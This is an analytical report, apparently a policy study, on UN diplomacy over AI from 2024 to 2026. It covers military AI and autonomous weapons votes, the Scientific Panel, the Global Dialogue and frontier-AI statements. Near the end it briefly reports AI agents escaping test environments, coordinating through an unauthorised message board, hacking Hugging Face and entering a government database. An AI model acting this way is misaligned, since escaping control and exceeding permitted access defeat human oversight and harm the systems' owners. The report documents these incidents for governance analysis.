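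Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that Russia had dropped the most disputed passages during the talks. According to RAPSI, other governments had accused Russia of setting up a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the summary of the Global Dialogue and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia kept wording on technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and help for developing countries. Chumakov said the states that voted against did not want these priorities written down, or disliked Russia's concern about a few companies and countries controlling the technology.

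The opponents gave other reasons. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft would influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called their objections mainly procedural. Some of this opposition may have had more to do with Russia's sponsorship than with the wording, since Russia was still at war in Ukraine, but the explanations given to the committee don't prove this.

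Mexico and Zambia took middle positions on the Russian draft, which concerned the needs of developing countries. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and dialogue. Zambia, whose ambassador had helped to write the Compact, was one of the governments best placed to judge the draft. It abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next dialogue.

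The draft is due to go to the plenary in December. Russia won 58 per cent of the votes for and against, enough for an ordinary resolution but not for one that needs a two-thirds majority. In 2018 its proposal for open cyber talks received 119 votes in the plenary. Even if the Assembly adopts the AI text, other sponsors will find its wording harder to reuse than that of the 2024 resolutions, because 57 governments have formally opposed it.

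### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the military track outside the UN. In February 2023 they co-hosted a summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain, where about 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a short call to action. At a second summit in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a longer "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

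The two governments took the subject to the First Committee in the autumn of 2024. Their draft was mild and, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, encouraged states to address the opportunities and the risks, including arms races, miscalculation and the spread of the technology to armed groups. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239, which also asked the Secretary-General to report on the subject.

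A year later the Netherlands returned with a request for three days of informal discussions in Geneva. A UN transcript records its delegate thanking a "core group" and 63 co-sponsors. The committee approved the text by 166 votes to 5, but this time the United States voted no, as did Russia. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, singles out their joint opposition. The request was still modest, but the American government had changed in January 2025. As with the Arms Trade Treaty, a US election mattered more to the sponsors than any change they could have made to the draft.

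The coalition still got what it asked for. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting of 15 to 17 June 2026 as the first of its kind under the UN. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin list the meeting and the Secretary-General's first report on military AI as signs that the subject was spreading through the UN. By mid-2026, however, the coalition had won discussions and a report but no limit on what any army may do with AI.

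Another draft in 2025 contained a real limit on AI in the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons. In the resolution, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, which is much stronger than the "encourages" of the civilian AI resolutions. NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) reprints the operative paragraphs.

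The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. A UN press release lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and French governments had already promised, in a joint paper in 2022, to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the resolution's wider wording, which covers communications and the early parts of the decision process as well as the decision to launch, or to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. The sponsors got strong wording by giving up the votes of most of the states that would have to follow it.

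Sponsors are easier to identify on the military track than on the civilian one, because the UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) names each draft's main sponsors separately from its co-sponsors and gives the votes.

### Autonomous weapons: New York votes, Geneva waits

Autonomous weapons are those that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Since 2017 the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties, unlike the closed expert groups on cyber security. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

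In 2023 Austria also began sponsoring resolutions on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty had done in 2006. In 2024 Austria added talks in New York for all UN members. More than 60 of them have not joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governs the talks in Geneva. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the New York talks as the first to include every state.

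Support for Austria's drafts in the First Committee has barely changed. Stop Killer Robots reports that they received 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, when 30 states co-sponsored the text and 5 voted against it. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the total for October 2026. Small changes in these totals mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the yes vote rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the 2024 plenary because five more governments, including Botswana and Grenada, recorded a vote.

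The Geneva talks had a deadline in 2026, when the convention held its review conference. In 2023 its members had told the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts finished in early September 2026 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

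Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to start negotiations. On 22 October a wider group of 50 countries, led by Ireland and including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate, with 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. The United Kingdom did not join them. The coalition made a precise request and had the form Whitfield recommends for peace diplomacy, a small core inside a wide group.

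The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), and Russia blocked the agenda that day. The conference ran past its scheduled end into Saturday 21 November. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target date of 2028.

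The coalition gained little over the 2023 mandate. That mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to elaborate the instrument itself. States have still not agreed whether it will be legally binding, and Løvold points out that this leaves room for more delay at a later meeting. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it watered down. The campaigners' description is more accurate, because the coalition asked for a draft in one year and got two years of further talks in which any party can block the outcome.

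The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as the opponents of binding rules. Their opposition is the main reason Austria and its allies cannot repeat what the Arms Trade Treaty's sponsors did in 2013. Austria and its allies have the votes to take a text to the General Assembly, but a treaty on autonomous weapons that passed over Russian and American objections would probably not bind either country. In 2013, the three governments that objected were not among the largest arms exporters, and the United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty.

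There are arguments for a treaty on autonomous weapons even if some major powers stay out. The 1997 landmine ban led many countries to destroy their stocks, although China, Russia and the United States never joined. A treaty could also give companies and allied armies a standard to meet. But much of the concern about autonomous weapons is about an arms race between the countries that would stay out. Austria's coalition has also not had long to win a negotiating mandate. The Arms Trade Treaty's sponsors won theirs three years after their first vote, with help from a new American government. Austria's first vote was also three years ago, but the American government has since become less supportive.

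Russia defended the consensus rule in Geneva and, within days, put its own AI draft to a majority vote in New York. In the same weeks, Ireland led the coalition that had been defeated under the consensus rule in Geneva, and spoke for the EU against Russia's draft. Both governments used the rules available in each forum, and neither has much claim to have acted on a principle about how the UN should decide.

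### One technology, two sets of texts

The civilian texts of 2024 were much easier to agree on because they excluded military AI. China, Russia and the United States could all accept them because nothing in them affected their armed forces. Every military AI text since then has gone to a vote. Excluding military AI does not guarantee agreement, as the vote on Russia's draft showed, but a sponsor who included it would also have to win over the largest military powers.

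Armed forces and civilians often use the same models, which complicates limiting the resolutions to non-military uses. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell their models to the public. The limit matters more for some provisions than for others.

The separation of military from civilian uses matters least for tests before release. Before a company knows all its customers, it can check whether its model could help someone design a virus, and the result is the same for a hospital and an air force. The separation still leaves a gap for models that a government builds for its own military or intelligence service, which would never enter the civilian system.

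Incident reporting is more exposed to the military exemption. Suppose a frontier model, while looking for weaknesses in a company's network, breaks into a power utility that nobody told it to touch. Under a civilian reporting rule, the developer would tell its government, which would tell other governments. The rule would not apply if a military cyber unit were running the same model, even though the fault would be in the model and the developer's other customers would need to know about it. The military case might also be more dangerous, because the unit may have switched off safeguards that ordinary users cannot.

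Exempting military sites would weaken verification most. Inspectors might count the advanced chips in a data centre or check how much computing power a training run used, but a government could put its most worrying project in an exempt site. A capability threshold would have the same weakness, since a state could avoid triggering it by classifying the work.

Other treaties have dealt with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and lets inspectors visit civilian factories as well as military sites. Its members, however, had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, whereas no major power is offering to give up military AI.

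The split also gives opponents two chances to object. When a sponsor raises dangerous models in a civilian forum, opponents can argue that the matter concerns international security and belongs in the First Committee. When the sponsor goes to the First Committee, they can reply that the Assembly has already created a panel and a dialogue on AI, even though resolution 79/325 confines both to non-military AI. The Security Council, which met on AI in September 2026, has no such limit, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

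## Capacity-building, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, 2024 to 2026: who convenes and who sits

In September 2024, two months after the General Assembly adopted its resolution on AI capacity-building, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. He made the proposal at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted while national leaders were in New York. The two countries launched the group there in December. According to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, more than 80 other countries sent representatives to the launch, including Brazil, Egypt, France, Indonesia, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

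Zambia was a shrewd choice of partner. Its ambassador, Chola Milambo, had just co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact, so he knew what most delegations wanted from the UN on digital questions. Zambia also has no frontier AI company, which made it harder to dismiss the group as a way to sell Chinese companies' products.

The UN was about to begin work on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the two bodies promised in the Compact. China and Zambia could invite anyone they liked to their group, but the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain were in charge of the draft that would determine how the UN chose the Panel's members and what the Dialogue was for.

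### Workshops and questionnaires

Thematic groups of friends usually form to get a subject into a UN text, but this one formed after China already had its text, the 2024 resolution. Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, said that China had tabled the resolution with a "core group" of states, and that the friends were to help implement the resolution and the Compact.

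The turnout at the launch does not show how many countries joined, since a government can send a diplomat to a first meeting without committing to anything. A group whose open meetings include both Russia and the United States would struggle to agree on positions. Fu's accounts of its work list meetings, training and cooperation projects, but no joint statements on draft resolutions.

By May 2025 China had held two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, for more than 180 participants from over 40 countries. China and Zambia had sent UN members and international organisations a questionnaire asking what they expected of the group. A year later, Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, counted four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states. The earlier total may include academics and company staff,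 so the two figures are hard to compare. If they cover the same kinds of people, the third workshop added fewer than 20. The group was about to host a regional workshop with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs in Zhejiang, for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

Two hundred people is about one for each UN member, too few to change what most governments can do with AI but enough to give China contacts in dozens of them. Fu said the workshops had let participants see the momentum of AI development first-hand, presumably referring to development in China.

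In May 2026 Fu asked the friends to promote open-source AI and to cooperate on computing power, data and skills. He also wanted them to support the Panel and the Dialogue, so that AI did not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". He had emphasised safety more at the launch, where he said that development needed robust guardrails and that AI "must always be under human control". He repeated neither point in 2026, but a sponsor who wanted a UN text on loss of control could still cite the launch speech to China.

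### Drafting the Panel and the Dialogue

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), by the co-facilitators Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, summarised two meetings with states and one with outside organisations. The co-facilitators warned readers not to take its contents as proposed wording. The Panel's design then changed with almost every draft.

| Draft, 2025 | Size of the Panel | Who chooses the members |
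|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts, plus a second body of 40 | The Secretary-General names the 20 experts |
| First revision, 15 May | 40 | A committee of 20, half of them elected by states and half named by the Secretary-General |
| Second revision, 4 June | 40 | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" after an open call, and the Assembly appoints |
| Third revision, 24 June | 40, with at most two of one nationality | The same, without the word "closed" |
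| Adopted text, 26 August | 40, with at most two of one nationality or affiliation | The same |

Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the two-tier version. The first revision merged the tiers but added a "Plenary on AI". According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Plenary would have been a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. It would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, elect half of the committee that picked its members, and set the date and place of the next Dialogue.

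The proposed Plenary stayed in the draft for 20 days. States discussed the first revision on 20 May, and the second, on 4 June, removed the body. The drafts do not record who objected. Some governments may have disliked the cost, and others may have thought that a political body would pressure the scientists. Its removal was probably the biggest loss in the negotiation for anyone who wants the UN to deal with frontier AI. A standing body of all members could have received incident reports, or met early if a developer reported a dangerous capability. Under the adopted text, states instead hear from the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, at a session of the Assembly where they can comment.

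The Panel also lost the prospect of its own staff. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) mentions a request for the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat. From the resolution's second revision onward, he was instead to find support "within existing resources".

The third revision required candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous draft had only encouraged. It also contained a limit of two members per nationality and barred UN employees. In August the limit became two per nationality or affiliation, so no company or university could have more than two people on the Panel. Negotiators also removed the reference to "other nominations", which left nominations from member states as the only ones the Secretary-General had to consider.

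The limit to civilian AI also grew tighter. In the second revision, the co-facilitators mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. In the third, they wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" civilian AI. In the adopted version, the UN General Assembly extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The change could matter for a report on models that find software flaws. Under the June wording, a Panel member could have argued that the limit applied only to the resolution and not to the Panel's research, but the August wording rules out that argument.

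States went back and forth on whether the process should end in a text on AI governance. In the first revision, the Dialogue's co-chairs would hold talks on a declaration for the UN General Assembly to adopt. In the second, the Assembly would only include a chapter on AI governance in its review of the Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027. In the third, the co-facilitators promised a full Assembly resolution, but they dropped it a few weeks later, over the summer, which left states roughly where they had been on 4 June.

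### Whose words they were

The speeches on the day of adoption are the best clue to who wanted what. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, which also covers the AI vote, reports that Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, listed capacity-building and full participation by developing countries as core priorities and said that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of companies, researchers and campaigners in the Dialogue.

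The changes in the drafts fit these accounts. Geographic balance and attention to countries at different levels of technological development suit the G77, and compulsory disclosure suits the EU. But both delegates were explaining a finished deal to their own side, and other governments may have wanted the same things.

The June drafts allow a closer test of whether the Chinese and Zambian friends influenced the text. In the second revision, one theme for the Dialogue was simply "capacity gaps". Three weeks later, that theme also covered access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing for developing countries. The draft also had a new theme on open-source software, open data and open AI models, and a new paragraph instructing UN agencies to take part in capacity-building. All three additions stayed in the adopted resolution and are close to what Fu asked the friends to promote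 the following May.

They also resemble older texts. The clause on computing skills follows a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which also lists the same three kinds of open technology as digital public goods. States adopted the Compact more than two months before the group's launch. Milambo, who co-facilitated the Compact, had more to do with its wording than the group of friends did.

Distinctively Chinese wording did not get into the adopted resolution. It lacks the clause on a fair and non-discriminatory business environment that China had secured in its own resolution a year earlier, and it does not mention "AI+", China's name for adding AI to existing industries and services. When Fu addressed the friends on 6 May 2025, nine days before the first revision came out, he did not mention the negotiation.

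China could influence the text more effectively through the G77, which represents well over half of the UN's members, than through the group of friends. The group of friends probably helped to keep delegates' attention on capacity-building, but the evidence does not show that it was responsible for any particular sentence.

### Forty seats

Secretary-General António Guterres published an open call for members, as the resolution required, and more than 2,600 people applied. The telecommunications agency ITU, the cultural agency UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates together, according to Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI after recorded vote* (2026). Guterres then recommended 40 of them.

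With at most two members of any nationality, a panel of 40 must include at least 20 nationalities. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, can hold no more than four seats between them. Many of the people who know frontier models best work in those two countries or for a handful of companies, so the limits keep some of them off the Panel, but they also give developing countries more reason to trust its reports. At least 153 of the 193 UN members will still have no national on the Panel, about as many as never had a seat on the first five expert groups on cyber security. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, though, and do not negotiate for their governments.

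The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The other 72 member states did not vote, probably in most cases because their delegates were not in the hall. The United States and Paraguay voted against (AP, 2026). The United States argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate, while Guterres called the appointment "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI".

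Tunisia and Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly voted on the Scientific Panel's 40 members. Ukraine said it was worried about the Russian member's links to state institutions, but the Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one person without opposing the other 39. The co-facilitators had removed the word "closed" from the draft in June, but the list still worked as a closed one. Voting on the whole list protects the Panel from bargaining over names and gives the Secretary-General's office most of the power over membership. A coalition that wanted its own experts on the Panel could nominate people and lobby that office, but it had no realistic way to change the list in the Assembly.

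American policy had also changed since the previous August, when the United States let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. A change of administration explains the American reversals on the Arms Trade Treaty and on military AI, but the same administration was in office for both decisions on the panel. Officials may have objected more to a panel with members than to one that existed only on paper, or their opposition may have hardened. Consensus on the resolution did not secure lasting American support, even though the drafters had weakened the text over the summer.

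The resolution also limits what the Panel can do about frontier AI. The Panel is to synthesise existing research in one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with shorter thematic briefs if needed. If published studies found that models above a certain level of capability could guide an untrained person through making a virus, the Panel could report the finding and explain how strong the evidence was, but it could not recommend that states adopt that level as a threshold. The resolution gives the Panel no right to test models itself or to demand unpublished results from developers.

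The formula resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports are also meant to inform policy without prescribing it. But governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and nothing in resolution 79/325 gives them that power over the AI Panel. Its members can therefore describe a risk that a powerful state would rather leave out. The drawback is that governments can more easily dismiss findings they haven't endorsed.

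The Panel had less than five months between its appointment and the Global Dialogue's July meeting in Geneva, where it was due to present its first report. When its co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, the European Union's delegate said the EU looked forward to the report, according to *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Delegations therefore had at most a little over two weeks to read it before the Dialogue opened, hardly enough for a small ministry to consult its experts and send instructions.

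The Panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029. The Assembly may decide the future of both the Panel and the Global Dialogue before then, when it reviews the Compact. That review gives American diplomats another chance to oppose the Panel.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, as the resolution had specified. For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly picks one developing and one developed country as co-chairs. The first were Estonia and El Salvador, whose ambassador was also chairing the UN's new cyber body.

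The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue and lets the co-chairs choose the main topics. Two directly concern safety. One is the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, the phrase American diplomats brought to the UN in 2024, and the other is transparency, accountability and human oversight. The remaining five are capacity gaps, the wider social and economic effects of AI, the compatibility of different countries' rules, human rights, and open-source technology. States did not list testing, incident reporting or capability thresholds, but the co-chairs could include all three under "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems without exceeding the mandate.

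The Dialogue is limited more by time than by its mandate. UN meetings usually last three hours, with two a day, so a two-day Dialogue has about 12 hours. If all 193 members spoke for three minutes each, they would take up almost ten, leaving just over two hours for the presentation of the Panel's report, the thematic discussions and any companies or campaigners who wanted to speak. That is too little time to negotiate a rule on frontier models, and the resolution does not ask the first Dialogue to negotiate anything.

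The Global Dialogue's official product is a summary drafted by its co-chairs. Governments do not have to approve the summary, so the co-chairs can record a proposal that some states dislike. This is the easiest way to get a phrase about loss of control into a UN document, but the phrase is not agreed language, and states that dislike it can say they never accepted it. The Assembly could turn parts of the summary into agreed language by repeating them in a resolution. Russia tried something similar in November, and other governments accused it of quoting selectively.

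The second Dialogue will matter more for the wording of UN texts. It will take place in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology, and its co-chairs are also charged with bringing governments to "common understandings on priority areas" before the Compact review. A coalition with views on frontier AI therefore has good reason to care which two countries get those posts. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs without a vote.

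Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's President, said that more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights. These counts don't measure agreement, because a leader who wanted cheap access to models and one who feared losing control of them would both be counted.

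The Dialogue is open to every country, but many governments may still be unable to send anyone. States left the travel costs of delegates from poorer countries to voluntary donations, which donors must make public. This helped keep the resolution cheap, but it meant that attendance depended partly on who offered to pay.

In the same month as the Geneva meeting, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, had proposed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Unlike the group of friends, it is an international organisation outside the UN, so the General Assembly does not approve its programme and the United States cannot force a vote on it there.

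Fu had told the friends in May that China supported a central role for the UN. In the same speech he listed several Chinese initiatives but left out the new organisation. China's support for the UN's role is compatible with the organisation if the organisation sticks to training and sharing technology. If it starts to write standards, it will compete with the Dialogue for the attention of governments that have one or two officials working on AI. China would then have more say over the agenda in Shanghai than it has in Geneva or New York, where the President of the General Assembly chooses the co-chairs.

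### Russia asks states to take stock

Russia's draft in the Second Committee was intended, according to RAPSI, to have governments review the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and confirm member states' support for both. Under Resolution 79/325, the first Dialogue had ended in a co-chairs' summary, which left states with no text of their own to adopt.

Russia borrowed language for at least one of its draft's 13 paragraphs from the American resolution that the Assembly adopted in March 2024. The Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes a clause from the draft saying that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and the American resolution contains almost the same words. Most of the governments that voted against the Russian draft had co-sponsored the American resolution.

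Russia's draft failed even though it used agreed language. Kommersant names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as its co-sponsors, while China's resolution on capacity-building had 143, including the United States. China did not co-sponsor Russia's draft, although the draft covered much of what Fu had asked the Group of Friends to support in May: a central role for the UN, help for developing countries, and the work of the Panel and the Dialogue.

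The draft still passed, by 79 votes to 57. Russian accounts, including the state-owned Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give five fewer abstentions than the UN does, but this does not affect the result.

The 57 votes against the AI draft are more revealing, because drafts on trade and on sand and dust storms drew only three each. A recorded vote was not unusual in itself, since 12 of the 13 drafts the committee approved at that meeting went to one. EconoTimes reports that the opponents of the AI draft included Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland, as well as the European Union and the other English-speaking allies of the United States. If all 27 EU members voted no, the governments named in that report account for 36 of the 57 votes. The other 21 came from countries that gave no widely reported reason.

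The EU rightly complained that the draft pre-empted a separate UN process. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue lead governments to common understandings, and a resolution passed in 2026 would let its sponsor settle some of the wording before they had begun. Russia answered that it was not duplicating anything, and Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making the rules. Russia was within its rights, because resolution 79/325 does not forbid states from reviewing the first year.

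Chumakov, speaking for Russia, said that Moscow had not set out to split the consensus on AI, and accused Western governments of using pretexts to put off important decisions. The delay he complained of was part of the timetable all states had accepted in 2025. Zambia, China's partner in the group of friends, made a complaint about funding that is harder to answer. The resolution had left funding to donors, and 15 months later Zambia, one of the governments that had done most to bring about the Dialogue, was still asking who would pay.

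## Frontier AI, September 2025 to November 2026: leaders' statements from New York to Paris

The General Assembly's civilian AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 cover AI in general and set no special rules for frontier models. People outside government were the first to press the Assembly for such rules. On 22 September 2025, as leaders arrived in New York for the Assembly's annual debate, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. About 70 organisations and more than 200 individuals backed it.

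The appeal called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things nobody should build or do with AI, and on ways to enforce the agreement. The organisers' suggested examples included letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human approval or that people cannot switch off. No government had written the appeal, so none was responsible for getting it onto the Assembly's agenda.

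In 2026 two groups of leaders issued statements on frontier AI, but neither included the deadline or a ban. In late 2025 the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, which covers one of the organisers' examples, but six nuclear-armed states voted against it. In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, the closest major powers had come to agreeing on a red line was a spoken understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping about military AI.

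### Norway and Finland collect signatures

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, issued the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, the day before that year's debate opened. The leaders who signed said they were acting because AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems, and because scientists and company executives were warning that development could outrun anyone's ability to manage the risks.

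The text that the President of Finland posted online is about a page long and contains three requests. Companies should write transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should explore an institution with the power to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

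The call for "mandatory" testing is weaker than it sounds because the leaders asked companies to put it in their own protocols, which requires no law. They did not promise to legislate. Some had little need to, because EU law has since August 2025 required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, and the president of the European Commission, which enforces those rules, also signed.

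Of the leaders' requests, the one to UN members goes furthest beyond anything the Assembly has adopted, though it asks them only to "explore" the proposed institution, thresholds and verification. If a developer's tests showed that a model could do AI research with no human help, the institution would call governments together. Under present arrangements, governments would have to wait for the yearly Global Dialogue or get the Security Council to meet. But the developer would probably be the first to know that its model had crossed a threshold, and might prefer not to announce it, so thresholds depend on verification, which the leaders mentioned in the same sentence.

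The list has 22 names because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Støre and the two Finns come first, and the others follow in roughly alphabetical order by country, much as a draft resolution separates main sponsors from co-sponsors. Most signatories are heads of state or government, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders of other countries can still sign the Call but cannot change its text. The list does not show which leaders the Norwegians and Finns asked without success.

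Eleven of the 20 countries belong to the UN's Western group, counting Türkiye. Four are in the Asia-Pacific group (Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), three in the Eastern European group and two, Kenya and South Africa, in the African group. None is in Latin America or the Caribbean. Five are members of the G77. The 20 are more regionally diverse than the G7 or the Bletchley hosts alone, though the Western group still has a majority.

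Neither the United States nor China signed, so the leaders who did were mostly making demands of companies based in other countries, although they can set conditions for selling in their own markets. Trump addressed the Assembly the day after the Call came out. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), he told delegates that his government "totally rejects" international control of the technology and described such control as a "globalist scheme". He would probably have rejected an institution that sets standards and checks compliance, however it was described.

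### France takes frontier AI to the Security Council

France did not sign the Call either, but it held the presidency of the Security Council that month. The presidency rotates monthly, and its holder draws up the programme of meetings, proposes speakers and presides. Members can object to holding a meeting, but the five permanent members cannot veto the meeting because the question is procedural. France could therefore put the subject before the United States, China and Russia as long as most of the Council accepted the meeting.

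France's foreign minister chaired the meeting on 23 September. The United Kingdom had convened the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the September meeting as the Council's first to concentrate on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The Council deals with threats to peace, so France had to explain why AI safety belonged there. It argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to get, particularly in cyber security, biology and chemistry.

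France could also point to recent incidents. As the Assembly's session opened, the UN's Scientific Panel published an account of a July incident in which a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the Council meeting, Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister and one of the Call's signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

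The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. So the company that built the escaped agents and the company they attacked both addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what three of them proposed:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He also wanted international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.
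- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to assess frontier models.

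The ban Amodei wanted resembles a red line, though one that governments could easily accept. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids members to develop biological weapons by any method. But the convention has no inspectors, so a new agreement would add to it if it included the checks Amodei also wanted.

In response, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China instead called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China had not signed the Call, although the Call's third request was for a form of global governance. It may not have been asked to sign. It may also have been reluctant to join a list led by two NATO members or to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories.

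France had called a briefing, where members listen and make statements without committing themselves. A resolution on frontier AI would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, and Kratsios had made the American position clear. Only three countries on the Call's list, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had seats on the Council in 2026.

France got more from its choice of speakers. Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration less than seven weeks after the Council meeting, which the signatories named among the efforts they were building on. The companies might have signed anyway, since the larger ones had been making voluntary safety promises since 2023. But the French government had put their proposals on the Council's record and then offered them a text containing similar proposals. Groups of friends try to control the agenda in the same way, but France could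 do it from an official post.

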